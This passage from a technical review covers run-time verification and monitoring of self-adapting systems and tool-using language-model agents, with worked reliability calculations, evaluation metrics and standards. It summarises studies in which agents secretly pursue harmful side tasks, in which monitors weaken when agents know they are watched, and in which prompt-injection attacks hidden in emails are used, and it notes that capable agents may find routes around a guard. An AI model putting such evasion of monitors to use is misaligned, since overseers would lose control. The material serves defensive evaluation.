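| Verify the plan | Simulates the plan and compares the result with the goal and the policy | The simulation predicts eight deletions a week and no loss of protected logs |
| Carry it out | Changes the settings in small steps, and goes back or enters a safe mode if a reading leaves its permitted range | Lower the limit by one point a day |
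| Validate the outcome | Compares the prediction with what happened | There were 14 deletions, so the system corrects its model |

Adaptive software usually runs a loop that monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using shared knowledge (MAPE-K). This loop does not specifically provide for checking a plan before executing it or checking the results afterwards. *Designing Cyber-Physical Systems for Runtime Self-Adaptation* (Horváth and Tavčar, 2021) presents the four stages as an extension of the loop.

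Tavčar and Horváth distinguish adjusting settings within permitted limits from changing the system's own control rules. A new rule can change behaviour much more, so the system has to simulate critical situations across the whole permitted range. Because this can take a long time, they suggest spreading the simulations over idle periods. They also recommend adding one rule at a time, arguing that the earlier rules then remain valid and the system has to check only the new one.

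The system must compare a new rule with the rules it is linked to, and it can use a connection graph like EVA's to do so. The argument for checking only the new rule is therefore too simple if it means checking that rule in isolation.

Their worked case is a robot vacuum cleaner. A basic model follows fixed rules, such as backing up 50 centimetres from an obstacle and turning right by a random angle between 30 and 60 degrees. A learning model goes through all four stages:

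1. It plans a route from what it knows about the room.
2. It checks that its hardware is ready, that the route is clear and that its settings comply with its policy.
3. It drives the route, stopping safely if it meets an obstacle.
4. It compares its map with its measurements and stores the corrections.

It cleans for only about an hour a day, so it can spend the rest of the time working on its own rules. It adds one rule, tries it for several hours of cleaning, and keeps the rule if the results are good.

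Tavčar and Horváth reason through this case but report no measurements. A real trial would need a strict standard for "good", because if a useless rule has an even chance of looking like an improvement, the robot will keep about half of the useless rules it tries. Tavčar and Horváth also state that small steps work if small changes have small effects and the system can always go back, but not where one setting can cause a catastrophe that even the safe mode cannot stop.

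### Sharing validation between designers and the system

Testing before release is expensive as well as incomplete. Tavčar, Duhovnik and Horváth (2020), in *From Validation of Medical Devices towards Validation of Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, cite a 2008 study of flight control that put such testing at 27 percent of development costs. The study estimated that, without new methods, verification and validation could reach 67 percent for newer systems.

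They therefore propose dividing the work. Before release, designers assess the risks, verify the critical components and test whether the system enters its safe mode in time. A team independent of the developers gives the final approval. After release, the system validates each change to itself, because the designers did not know what its configuration and surroundings would be at that moment.

However, a system that judges its own changes may repeat the error that led to them. Suppose the disk sensor is stuck at 100 percent:

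1. The system plans to delete logs after 14 days instead of 30.
2. The simulation starts from the false reading and predicts that usage will fall to 80 percent.
3. The system deletes the logs.
4. The sensor still reads 100 percent. The system concludes that its model overestimated the effect, and plans to delete logs after seven days.

All four stages work as designed, and the system deletes more logs each time. Validation would have caught the error if it had used a reading from another source, such as the server's own report of free space.

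Tavčar and colleagues acknowledge that validating a system's ability to validate itself is an open topic. In the near future, they expect a supervisory mechanism to allow changes only within predefined limits. In the long term, they want systems to set their own constraints and develop their own validation methods. This would make the validation problem more serious, because a mistaken system could loosen the limit that would have stopped it. A cautious design lets the system choose settings but prevents it from editing the requirements, the permitted ranges or the monitors.

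The procedure for run-time self-validation is still a proposal. Tavčar and colleagues describe it as a general model without an implementation. Horváth and Tavčar wrote in 2021 that systems with learning mechanisms could change their operation only within limits and with resources that their designers had set. Language-model agents that write their own notes and scripts are less restricted.

### Quantitative verification at run time

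Researchers have built and tested more of the second stage, verifying a plan, for requirements that involve probabilities or costs. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, start from the relation

*S*, *D* ⊨ *R*

which means that the requirements *R* follow from the specification *S* of the system and the assumptions *D* about its surroundings. When *D* changes, the software has to check whether *R* still follows and, if not, find a new *S*.

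Their example is a medical system that analyses patients' data and then raises an alarm, changes a drug or does nothing. One requirement is that the probability of a failed alarm after a request for an analysis must not exceed 0.005. The model is a Markov chain, in which 12 percent of successful analyses lead to an alarm. If the analysis service fails with probability *y* and the alarm service with probability *x*, the probability in question is

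*P* = (1 − *y*) · 0.12 · *x*

With *y* = 0.0015 and *x* = 0.04, *P* is 0.0048 and the system meets the requirement. If *x* rises to 0.045, *P* is 0.0054 and it does not. The software works in three steps:

1. It records successes and failures, and updates *x* and *y* by Bayesian learning.
2. It recalculates *P* and compares it with the limit.
3. If *P* is too high, it looks for another alarm service and switches only if the new combination meets the requirements.

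This can give an early warning. Patients can also trigger the alarm directly, and if those calls start to fail, the estimate of *x* rises. The software can then predict that alarms after an analysis will fail too often, even if none has failed yet.

Reanalysing a large Markov chain from the beginning after each update would be slow, and Calinescu and colleagues describe two faster methods. In the first, software derives a formula such as the one for *P* once, before release, and then only inserts new numbers, which takes negligible time regardless of the system's size. In the second, it divides the model into groups of states that can all reach one another, and reuses the results for groups that a change does not affect. This second method cut verification time by up to a factor of 100. Software can also use a formula to find which parameter matters most. *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative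 verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*, by Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, combines this form of sensitivity analysis with verification.

Calinescu and colleagues tried the approach on managing power, allocating data-centre resources and selecting online services. It was fast enough for small and medium-sized systems. They write that it provides irrefutable proof that a reconfiguration is correct, but the proof applies to the model, whose numbers are estimates.

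### A repair with one retry

Suppose the repair tool succeeds with probability *p*, and the system tries once more if the first attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², so the reliability is

*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

If *r* must be at least 0.99, *p* must be at least 0.9. The reliability is 0.9936 when *p* = 0.92, which passes, and 0.9856 when *p* = 0.88, which fails.

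However, the system has to estimate *p* from past first attempts. The table uses 95 percent Wilson intervals, a standard way to calculate the range of values of *p* compatible with the data.

| Successful first attempts | Interval for *p* | Interval for *r* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 of 100 | 0.850–0.959 | 0.9775–0.9983 | not yet decided |
| 920 of 1,000 | 0.902–0.935 | 0.9903–0.9958 | satisfied |
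| 88 of 100 | 0.802–0.930 | 0.9607–0.9951 | not yet decided |
| 880 of 1,000 | 0.858–0.899 | 0.9799–0.9897 | violated |

100 attempts are too few to distinguish an adequate tool from an inadequate one. At 20 repairs a day, 1,000 attempts take 50 days, and an update to the tool during that time makes the earlier attempts weaker evidence. The system therefore needs a rule for what to do until it has enough data, such as keeping the old version available or asking an operator to confirm repairs. If it recalculates the interval every day, the interval must also be wider, for the same reason that daily tests for drift need a stricter limit.

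More data on first attempts cannot correct a false assumption of independence. Suppose 2 percent of repairs fail however often the tool tries, because the disk is physically broken. First attempts still succeed 92 percent of the time overall, so among the other 98 percent of repairs, an attempt fails with probability 0.06/0.98 ≈ 0.061. The reliability with one retry is then

1 − (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.061²) ≈ 0.976

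which is well below the requirement, although the formula for independent attempts gives 0.9936. The retries would reveal the problem, since only about 70 percent of them would succeed instead of 92 percent. The software should therefore record first attempts and retries separately.

### Certificates that depend on the other systems

A failure rate can be updated from experience, but a newly connected system has no history with its partners. Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates for this situation. Safety experts write and approve the certificate before release, and a program evaluates it when systems connect.

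A round baler, for example, can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, even if another manufacturer built the tractor. Because nobody can certify every pair of machines in advance, the baler's certificate lists several guarantees and, for each one, the demands that the tractor and other devices must meet. It can also require run-time evidence, such as a position reading far from any houses.

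A similar certificate for the repair tool might have three levels:

| Guarantee | Demands on other systems | Run-time evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *g*₁: safe automatic repairs | *d*₁: revocations arrive within 3 seconds; *d*₂: operators can restore every checkpoint | *e*₁: a test revocation arrived in time |
| *g*₂: safe repairs under supervision | *d*₂ | *e*₂: an operator is watching |
| *g*₃: safe diagnostics, no repairs | none | none |

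In logical notation, *g*₁ = *d*₁ ∧ *d*₂ ∧ *e*₁, *g*₂ = *d*₂ ∧ *e*₂, and *g*₃ is always true. Evaluation starts with the systems that make no demands on others. Their guarantees meet the demands of the systems that depend on them. This continues up to the complete application, which then uses the best guarantee available. If the approval service starts sending messages in batches every ten seconds, *d*₁ becomes false. The repair tool then requires an operator to watch, and if no operator is available, it runs only diagnostics.

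People still make the difficult safety judgement, because the program only evaluates formulas that experts have already examined. But the certificates must use terms in the same sense as those formulas. The backup service might call a checkpoint "restorable" once it has stored the file, while the repair tool's experts meant that someone had tested a restoration. The demand would then appear to be met when it is not. The time available for the evaluation also varies. A farmer can leave the tractor parked until it finishes, but cars coordinating at a junction have to complete it while moving.

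### Rechecking only the affected parts

When a component changes in Johnson and colleagues' framework, its verification agent repeats its check and notifies the agent of the group the component belongs to. The group's agent collects the new result, repeats the group's check and notifies the next level up in the hierarchy. If a component joins, the framework creates a verification agent for it and gives the group's agent a new plan that includes its results. If a component leaves, the group's agent deletes the old result before repeating the check, so that no conclusion depends on a component that has left.

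Suppose a system has 1,000 components in groups of ten, those groups form larger groups of ten, and so on up to the whole system. Checking everything takes 1,000 checks of components and 111 of groups. A change to one component requires four checks, one of the component and one of each of the three groups that contain it. If the component still meets the contract on which its group's check relied, the group's result remains valid and that check need not be repeated.

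The saving depends on a complete list of dependencies. If 300 components use the same language model, replacing it affects all 300 and most of the groups above them. But if a dependency is undeclared, such as a shared temporary folder, the framework does not repeat checks that a change has invalidated. Johnson and colleagues built a prototype and applied it to the control software of an industrial sorting system, where the structure is explicit. Groups of language-model agents rarely have such a clear structure.

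### Longer tasks and new tools

An updated model may also be able to do things its predecessor could not. The research organisation METR measures this by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR has each model attempt each task about eight times and measures how long people take. It then fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, which can be written as

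P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

The 50 percent time horizon is the *t* at which this probability is one half, so log *t* = *a*/*b*. It measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the model runs. A model fails half the tasks at its horizon.

METR's January 2026 table gives a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. The figure first reported for Opus 4.6 was roughly 14.5 hours, but METR corrected an error in its calculation in March 2026, so the figures for the two models are not strictly comparable. Changes to the set of tasks also affect the results. The January update raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. These differences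 are small compared with the increase from one hour to about 12.

Errors have more chances to occur in longer tasks. Suppose each action independently has a 0.1 percent chance of an unsafe effect that no monitor catches. The chance of at least one such effect is then 2 percent in a task of 20 actions and 21 percent in a task of 240. An approval given at the start of a longer task also covers less of what follows, because the approver could not foresee most of the later steps. A task that takes all day should therefore have several decision boundaries at which someone can review the plan, and each approval should have a time limit.

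New tools require new classifications. An agent that has learned to write scripts can combine permitted commands into an operation that nobody has classified, such as copying a database and then deleting the original. A gate that checks only named tools would register this as a single call to "run script". Engineers can run scripts in an environment where every command with lasting effects passes through the gate. They can also reject any tool that the monitor does not recognise.

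### Checks that keep up and checks that fall behind

Some checks remain equally difficult however capable the reasoner becomes. Others require the checker to understand the conclusion.

| Check | Does a more capable reasoner make it harder? |
|---|---|
| Did an approval come within the last six steps? | no, if every repair still passes through the gate |
| Does each line of a proof certificate follow? | no, although the proof may be longer |
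| Can the system write a file to the disk? | no |
| Is an unfamiliar diagnosis plausible? | yes |
| Does a long program contain a hidden fault? | yes |
| Did the model leave out an important alternative? | yes |

The guard only counts steps, whichever model makes the request. The condition in the first row still matters because a more capable agent may find a way to repair a server without making a request that the guard can detect. Engineers should therefore search again for ways around the guard whenever the model changes.

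Two studies from 2025 examined what happens when a weaker model checks a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how models of different ability performed in four games between an overseer and the model it oversees. They used the results to estimate the success of a chain in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks the next. They used Elo ratings, the system known from chess, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten games out of eleven. The table shows their estimates for a 400-point gap.

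| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in program code | 10.0% |
| War games | 9.4% |

These percentages come from a fitted model of simplified games, so they are not estimates of how often a real monitor would fail. The differences between the games are more informative. Oversight did much better in debate, where an opponent points out weaknesses to the judge, than when the overseer had to find a flaw in code on its own.

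*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, by Kale, Zhang and colleagues, is closer to the incident-response system. They had language models read the records of agents that were secretly pursuing a harmful side task, such as passing on private data. The monitors' performance depended heavily on how they processed the records, and weaker models could reliably monitor stronger agents when they combined summaries of sections with reading them in order. But the monitors became much less reliable when the agents knew they were being monitored. A test with unsuspecting agents may therefore overstate how well a monitor will work against a capable agent that has worked out how its own system operates.

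The builders can sometimes use a check that does not require ability comparable to the component's. Suppose a new model proposes reorganising how the database stores its files, and no operator can tell whether its reasoning is sound. They can ask the model to predict measurable results, such as response times and the number of records afterwards, then test those predictions by trying the change on a copy. Nobody has to follow the model's reasoning, but the trial tests only the properties that someone thought to measure. A change that slowly corrupts old records might pass a one-day trial.

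A new model can also go through the same kind of trial as a rule from another site, making suggestions that the system does not carry out. If reviewers find no unsafe suggestions in 300 incidents, the rate of unsafe suggestions is probably below 1 percent, provided that the reviewers can recognise them. Recognising them becomes harder as models improve, so the trial should include some deliberately unsafe suggestions to measure how many the reviewers miss.

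## Measuring how well the checks work

If a test shows that the checks in the incident-response system catch 94 percent of unsafe actions, an operator still does not know how many safe repairs the checks block, how late the alarms come or whether the system finishes its work. Those questions require other measures, and each measure can mislead when reported alone.

### Six measures

| Measure | Definition | What can go unnoticed |
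|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of unsafe actions that the checks flag | A monitor that flags every action scores 100 percent |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless actions that the checks flag | A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0 percent |
| Delay | Time from a violation to the alarm | Missed violations have no delay, so they drop out of the average |
| Coverage | Share of requirements that some monitor can decide | The one requirement without a monitor may be the one about deleting data |
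| Overhead | Extra time, memory or computing cost | A low average can include a few verdicts that arrive too late |
| Safe success rate | Share of tasks completed correctly and without violating the safety property | A task that ends in a harmless stop counts the same as one that destroys data |

When comparing systems, engineers should report the number and severity of unsafe outcomes as well as the safe success rate. Two systems that each complete 60 of 100 tasks safely both have a safe success rate of 60 percent, even if one stops and calls an operator in the remaining 40 tasks while the other wipes a server in each of them.

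Dantas and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between systems. The buyer sets a minimum coverage and a maximum overhead, then picks the system with the highest safe success rate among those that meet both limits. None of the 38 studies in their review reports all three figures consistently enough to apply it.

### When unsafe actions are rare

Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions, ten of them unsafe. The checks detect 94 percent of the unsafe actions and wrongly flag 1 percent of the harmless ones.

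| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 9.4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

About 9 of the 109 alarms, or 8.6 percent, are real. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 9.1 percent, because almost all the alarms come from harmless actions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise the share of real alarms to 48 percent.

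The share also depends on the mix of actions. In a test set with equal numbers of unsafe and harmless actions, 99 percent of the same checks' alarms would be real. A figure that carries over better from a test to a deployment is the likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio is 94. The odds that an action is unsafe start at 10 to 9,990, and an alarm raises them to about 1 to 11.

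A second check on the flagged actions can remove many false alarms. If it confirms 90 percent of the real alarms and 5 percent of the false ones, about 8.5 real and 5 false alarms remain, so 63 percent are real. However, overall detection falls to 85 percent. The second check must use different evidence, or it may confirm the same false alarms.

### When runs are long

The probability of a false alarm during a complete run can be much higher than the false-alarm rate per step. If each step of a faultless run independently has probability *f* of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

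| False alarms per step | Faultless 20-step runs with an alarm | Faultless 200-step runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% |

If every alarm stopped the run, a system with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step would finish only 13 percent of its faultless 200-step runs. Interrupting only 5 percent of them would require a rate of about 0.026 percent, or one false alarm per 3,900 steps.

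In practice, false alarms often cluster. If all of them come from one misclassified tool that 5 percent of runs use, at most 5 percent of runs will have a false alarm, however long the runs are. Engineers should therefore count interrupted runs directly, grouped by length, and use the formula only for a first estimate.

### Injecting faults

Real violations may be too rare for engineers to measure a detection rate, so they cause some on purpose in a copy of the system. The faults they introduce should affect the monitors as well as the components the monitors check.

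| Injected fault | Expected response | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A repair request without approval | The guard rejects it | A path around the guard |
| A disk sensor stuck at 100 percent | The write test contradicts the diagnosis | Two checks that share a sensor |
| A revocation that arrives 12 seconds late | The assumption monitor raises an alarm | Clocks that disagree, or no monitor for the delay |
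| Diagnostic events that never reach the monitor | The monitor reports that it is out of sync | An old approval that appears recent |
| A crashed monitor | The software blocks repairs and tells the operator | A fail-open default |

The test also needs harmless cases that resemble violations, such as an approval exactly six steps old, to measure false alarms near the limit.

A combined detection rate depends on the mix of faults the engineers chose. Suppose the checks catch 99 percent of missing approvals and 40 percent of wrong diagnoses. A test with nine missing approvals for every wrong diagnosis gives a combined rate of 93 percent, and the reverse mix gives 46 percent. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of fault avoids this problem. Each rate is still uncertain if it comes from only a few faults. If the checks catch all 20 injected faults of one kind, their true detection rate could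 still be as low as 86 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

Fault injection covers only faults somebody thought of. Recorded traces add others, because the agents and attackers in them did things the monitor's designers may not have expected.

### Replaying recorded traces

In a replay, a program feeds stored events to a monitor in their original order and compares the monitor's verdicts with the known outcome. Engineers can test several versions of a rule on the same behaviour without running an agent.

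Replaying a recorded run cannot show what an agent would have done after a monitor blocked it. Suppose a recorded agent requests a repair without approval, carries it out and sends a report. If a monitor had rejected the request, the agent might have obtained approval, given up or run the repair from a script. The recorded repair and report are therefore not evidence of how the system would behave with the monitor switched on.

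A replay can measure whether and when an alarm would first occur, but it cannot measure a safe success rate. In the τ-Bench study by Sah and colleagues, blocked agents usually failed to find a safe alternative, which only a live test could show. The usual order is to compare many versions of a rule by replay, then test the best few with a running agent.

### Removing one monitor at a time

Engineers measure what each monitor contributes by repeating a test with that monitor switched off, as Ferrando did with the monitors for approvals and reports. Any problems that then go undetected are ones that only that monitor caught.

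A monitor may still be necessary even if removing it doesn't change the test results. The test may contain no fault of the kind that monitor detects, or another monitor may catch the same faults, in which case they get through only when both are removed. Engineers should therefore also test removing monitors in pairs. Where a missed fault would be serious, they should keep some overlap in case one monitor crashes.

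### Formal monitors on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Nikolaos Kekatos and colleagues, is a detailed example of replay. The researchers used published traces rather than running an agent. They checked the traces with MonPoly, an existing tool for monitoring rules written in first-order temporal logic with time limits. Most of the traces came from AgentDojo, which tests agents against instructions hidden in the emails and other data they read. STAC supplied 483 attacks made of tool calls that look harmless individually.

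The monitor checked five rules. Each required an earlier approval for one kind of action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or controlling a device or setting. The first rule was:

G ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → O approved(*a*))

In one STAC trace, the agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool to confirm the deletion and deleted the entry. The monitor raised no alarm because the confirmation came before the deletion. In another trace, the agent sent data out with no approval anywhere in the trace, and the monitor flagged it.

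The table also includes R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

| Traces | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo row counts only successful attacks. The STAC result means little by itself, since a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. Three other monitoring programs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC traces. This is good evidence that MonPoly evaluated the formulas correctly, but it doesn't test the formulas or the classification of tools, which were the same for all four programs. The score on R-Judge is low because most of its unsafe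 records involve harmful content, such as bad advice, which can't be detected from the order of tool calls.

The study has no live baseline. Kekatos and colleagues do not compare the replay with AgentDojo's own defences, because the published results for those defences come from running agents. The most informative baseline is a simple list of risky actions. The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so the condition "approved earlier" was never true, and such a list would have given the same verdicts as the temporal formulas. The 70.1 percent is therefore not evidence that temporal logic helps.

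The results also varied greatly between types of task.

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack messages | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |

The high detection rate for banking may overstate how well the checks catch attacks. The study counted an attack as detected if any rule raised an alarm anywhere in the run, but four out of five harmless banking runs also raised an alarm. Many of the detections may therefore be alarms about the user's own payments.

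Measurements of delay need the same caution. An alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4 percent of the successful attacks, usually one call earlier. The first alarm came at the final call in 17.7 percent, and there was no alarm in 29.9 percent. But an early alarm about a legitimate payment would not alert an operator to the attack.

The study counted the attacks that only one rule detected, which would go undetected if that rule were removed. The last column is derived from these counts.

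| Rule removed | Attacks no longer detected | Remaining detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 491 | 44.7% |
| Deleting or cancelling | 259 | 56.7% |
| Moving money | 243 | 57.5% |
| Controlling devices or settings | 38 | 68.2% |
| Switching off a protection | 0 | 70.1% |

The last rule never raised an alarm because these tasks contain no tool for switching off a protection. It could still be essential in a system that has one.

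Rules that use a trace's history did better than the list of risky actions. Besides the bank-transfer rule described earlier, Kekatos and colleagues tested one that flags an email only if its recipient is not in earlier directory data. Compared with flagging every email or other export of data, this rule reduced the share of harmless office runs flagged from 15.2 to 10.9 percent, while detection fell from 42.5 to 39.2 percent. Across the harmless runs of all the recorded models, the two refined rules removed 112 false alarms and added none, which Kekatos and colleagues report as highly significant. However, the refined rules can only remove alarms, so this comparison could not have favored the broader rules. It is more useful evidence that the refined rules removed a larger proportion of false alarms than of detections.

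Several other limits affect the figures:

- There were only 123 harmless runs with GPT-4o, so the 95 percent interval for the share flagged runs from 22 to 38 percent.
- The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024. Across the 22 sets of undefended runs that AgentDojo provides, detection ranged from 48 to 92 percent.
- The corrections to the classification of tools, described earlier, came after the first results. They raised detection from 61.6 to 70.1 percent and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7 to 29.3 percent. Other reasonable classifications gave detection rates from 69 to 80 percent and flagged 26 to 44 percent of harmless runs.
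- The recorded traces have no timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. MonPoly judged these correctly, which shows that it handles such rules but not that they catch real attacks.

Computing cost was not an obstacle. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second and used no more than 14 megabytes of memory.

The false alarms are a much bigger problem. If ten of 10,000 runs contained a successful attack, the five rules would flag about seven of them along with 2,927 harmless runs, so about one alarm in 420 would be real. The researchers consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking actions, though with attacks this rare, reviewers would have to read almost a third of all runs.

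### How certain the published evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims in their review with GRADE, a system from medical research. It has four levels: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. A rating of Very Low does not mean that a claim is false. It means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Each claim started at High and lost one level for each of these problems:

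| Problem | Example of when it applies |
|---|---|
| Study limitations | The researchers tested one family of models or released no code |
| Inconsistency | Independent studies disagree |
| Indirectness | The test used a narrow or simulated task |
| Imprecision | Only one study supports the claim |

The claim that enforcement leaves few tasks completed safely is rated Very Low, down three levels, because it rests on one study of one type of task, without confidence intervals. The claim that formal run-time rules achieve full compliance in restricted settings and the claim about ProbGuard's early warnings are also rated Very Low.

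The two claims rated Moderate are that no agent on one large safety benchmark scored above 60 percent, and that language models translate requirements into temporal logic with over 90 percent correct syntax. The second claim is less certain than its rating implies, because GPT-4o's syntax was correct in only 67 to 78 percent of cases on the NeuroNL2LTL benchmark mentioned earlier.

The grades are fairly generous. GRADE normally starts evidence from observational studies at Low, but Dantas and colleagues started at High because benchmarks have fixed tasks and automatic scoring. They advise readers who prefer the stricter start to lower every rating by one level. The two Moderate claims would then be Low, and the other seven would not change because they already have the lowest grade.

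The review also has weaknesses of its own. One person selected the studies in May 2026 and did not keep the individual screening records. In September three of the authors, including that person, repeated the search and independently judged the titles and abstracts of 37 papers. They agreed unanimously on 32, with a kappa of 0.81, which is good agreement. However, the check also exposed several problems:

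- The repeated search found only 13 of the 38 studies in the review.
- All three authors accepted 11 papers that were not in the review, ten of which had been available during the first search.
- All three rejected three studies that were in it, including the person who had originally selected them. These are among the four studies behind the claim about syntax.
- Nobody repeated the reading of full papers or the extraction of data.

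The last omission matters because at least one entry appears to be wrong. The review states that none of its studies reports how enforcement affects total task time, and it lists Agent-C's overhead as "not quantified", but Kamath and colleagues give times per task with and without Agent-C. These problems make the review's counts of studies by type less reliable than they look. They do not overturn its main conclusion, because more careful selection would not turn single studies into replicated ones.

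### From results to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each, along with any remaining doubt. Suppose the main claim is "The repair tool starts no repair without a recent approval and a recent checkpoint". With invented test results, the case might contain:

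| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every repair passes through the guard | Engineers tried all 12 known repair commands without approval, and the guard blocked each one | A new script may combine other commands into a repair |
| The guard applies the rule correctly | It agreed with an independent program on all test traces, including ages at each limit | Both programs may implement the wrong limits |
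| Approval events are genuine | Application code checks each approval with the approval service | An attacker may control that service |
| A failed monitor blocks repairs | The software blocked repairs in all 300 injected crashes and timeouts | The true failure rate could be up to 1 percent, and higher for other kinds of failure |

The evidence has to match the claim. A 94 percent detection rate cannot show that no unsafe repair occurs, but together with an estimate of how often the system attempts unsafe repairs, it might support a claim that they stay below a certain number per year.

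Each doubt should lead to a decision. The engineers might run scripts in a restricted environment, ask the author of the rule to confirm the limits, and accept the 1 percent. They should also record what would reopen the case, such as a new repair tool or a repair that appears in the server's log but not in the guard's.

### Aviation standards

The closest existing standard for such evidence comes from aviation. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, applies mainly to drones that contain software, such as machine learning, that nobody can certify by the usual methods. As in the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control to a trusted recovery function when the complex software misbehaves. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

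| Subject | What the designer has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Quantify all delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery | mandatory |
| Coverage | Calculate where the protection works, and use the system only there | mandatory |
| Failed checks | Detect and handle failures of the monitor and the other protective parts | mandatory |
| False alarms | Set an acceptable rate in the specification of the larger system | recommended |
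| Switching | Prevent frequent switching between the two controllers | recommended |

Coverage here refers to operating conditions, not requirements. It is *M* ∩ *F*, where *M* is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and *F* is the set in which at least one recovery function works. Suppose the incident-response system's monitors work on 90 of 100 servers, and operators can restore checkpoints on 85. If 78 servers are in both groups, coverage is 78 percent, and the system should not make automatic repairs on the other 22.

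The standard leaves the acceptable false-alarm rate to the designer and warns against using a monitor to make up for poor design of the complex software. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) calls for stronger assurance of the monitor than of the software it observes, and for evidence that no failure of a machine-learning component can make the monitor fail. A monitor that shares a server with a language model would not meet the second requirement if the model could use up all the memory.

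ED-324, a separate standard on developing aircraft equipment with machine learning, was still a draft in 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on it that August. In the same month, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing the standard, gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's list of documents gave 31 December 2026.

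### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must:

- set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks
- actively collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime
- use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems
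- analyse its interaction with other AI systems where relevant
- include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation

The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the plan. Providers that already have a monitoring system under certain EU product laws can add these elements to it if the protection is equivalent.

Article 72 requires providers to collect evidence about a system over its lifetime. It does not require a monitor that can block an action, and it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum number of false alarms. A provider could meet the duty partly with records from run-time monitors, but would also have to collect outcomes that no monitor detected, such as a repair that damaged a server without raising an alarm.
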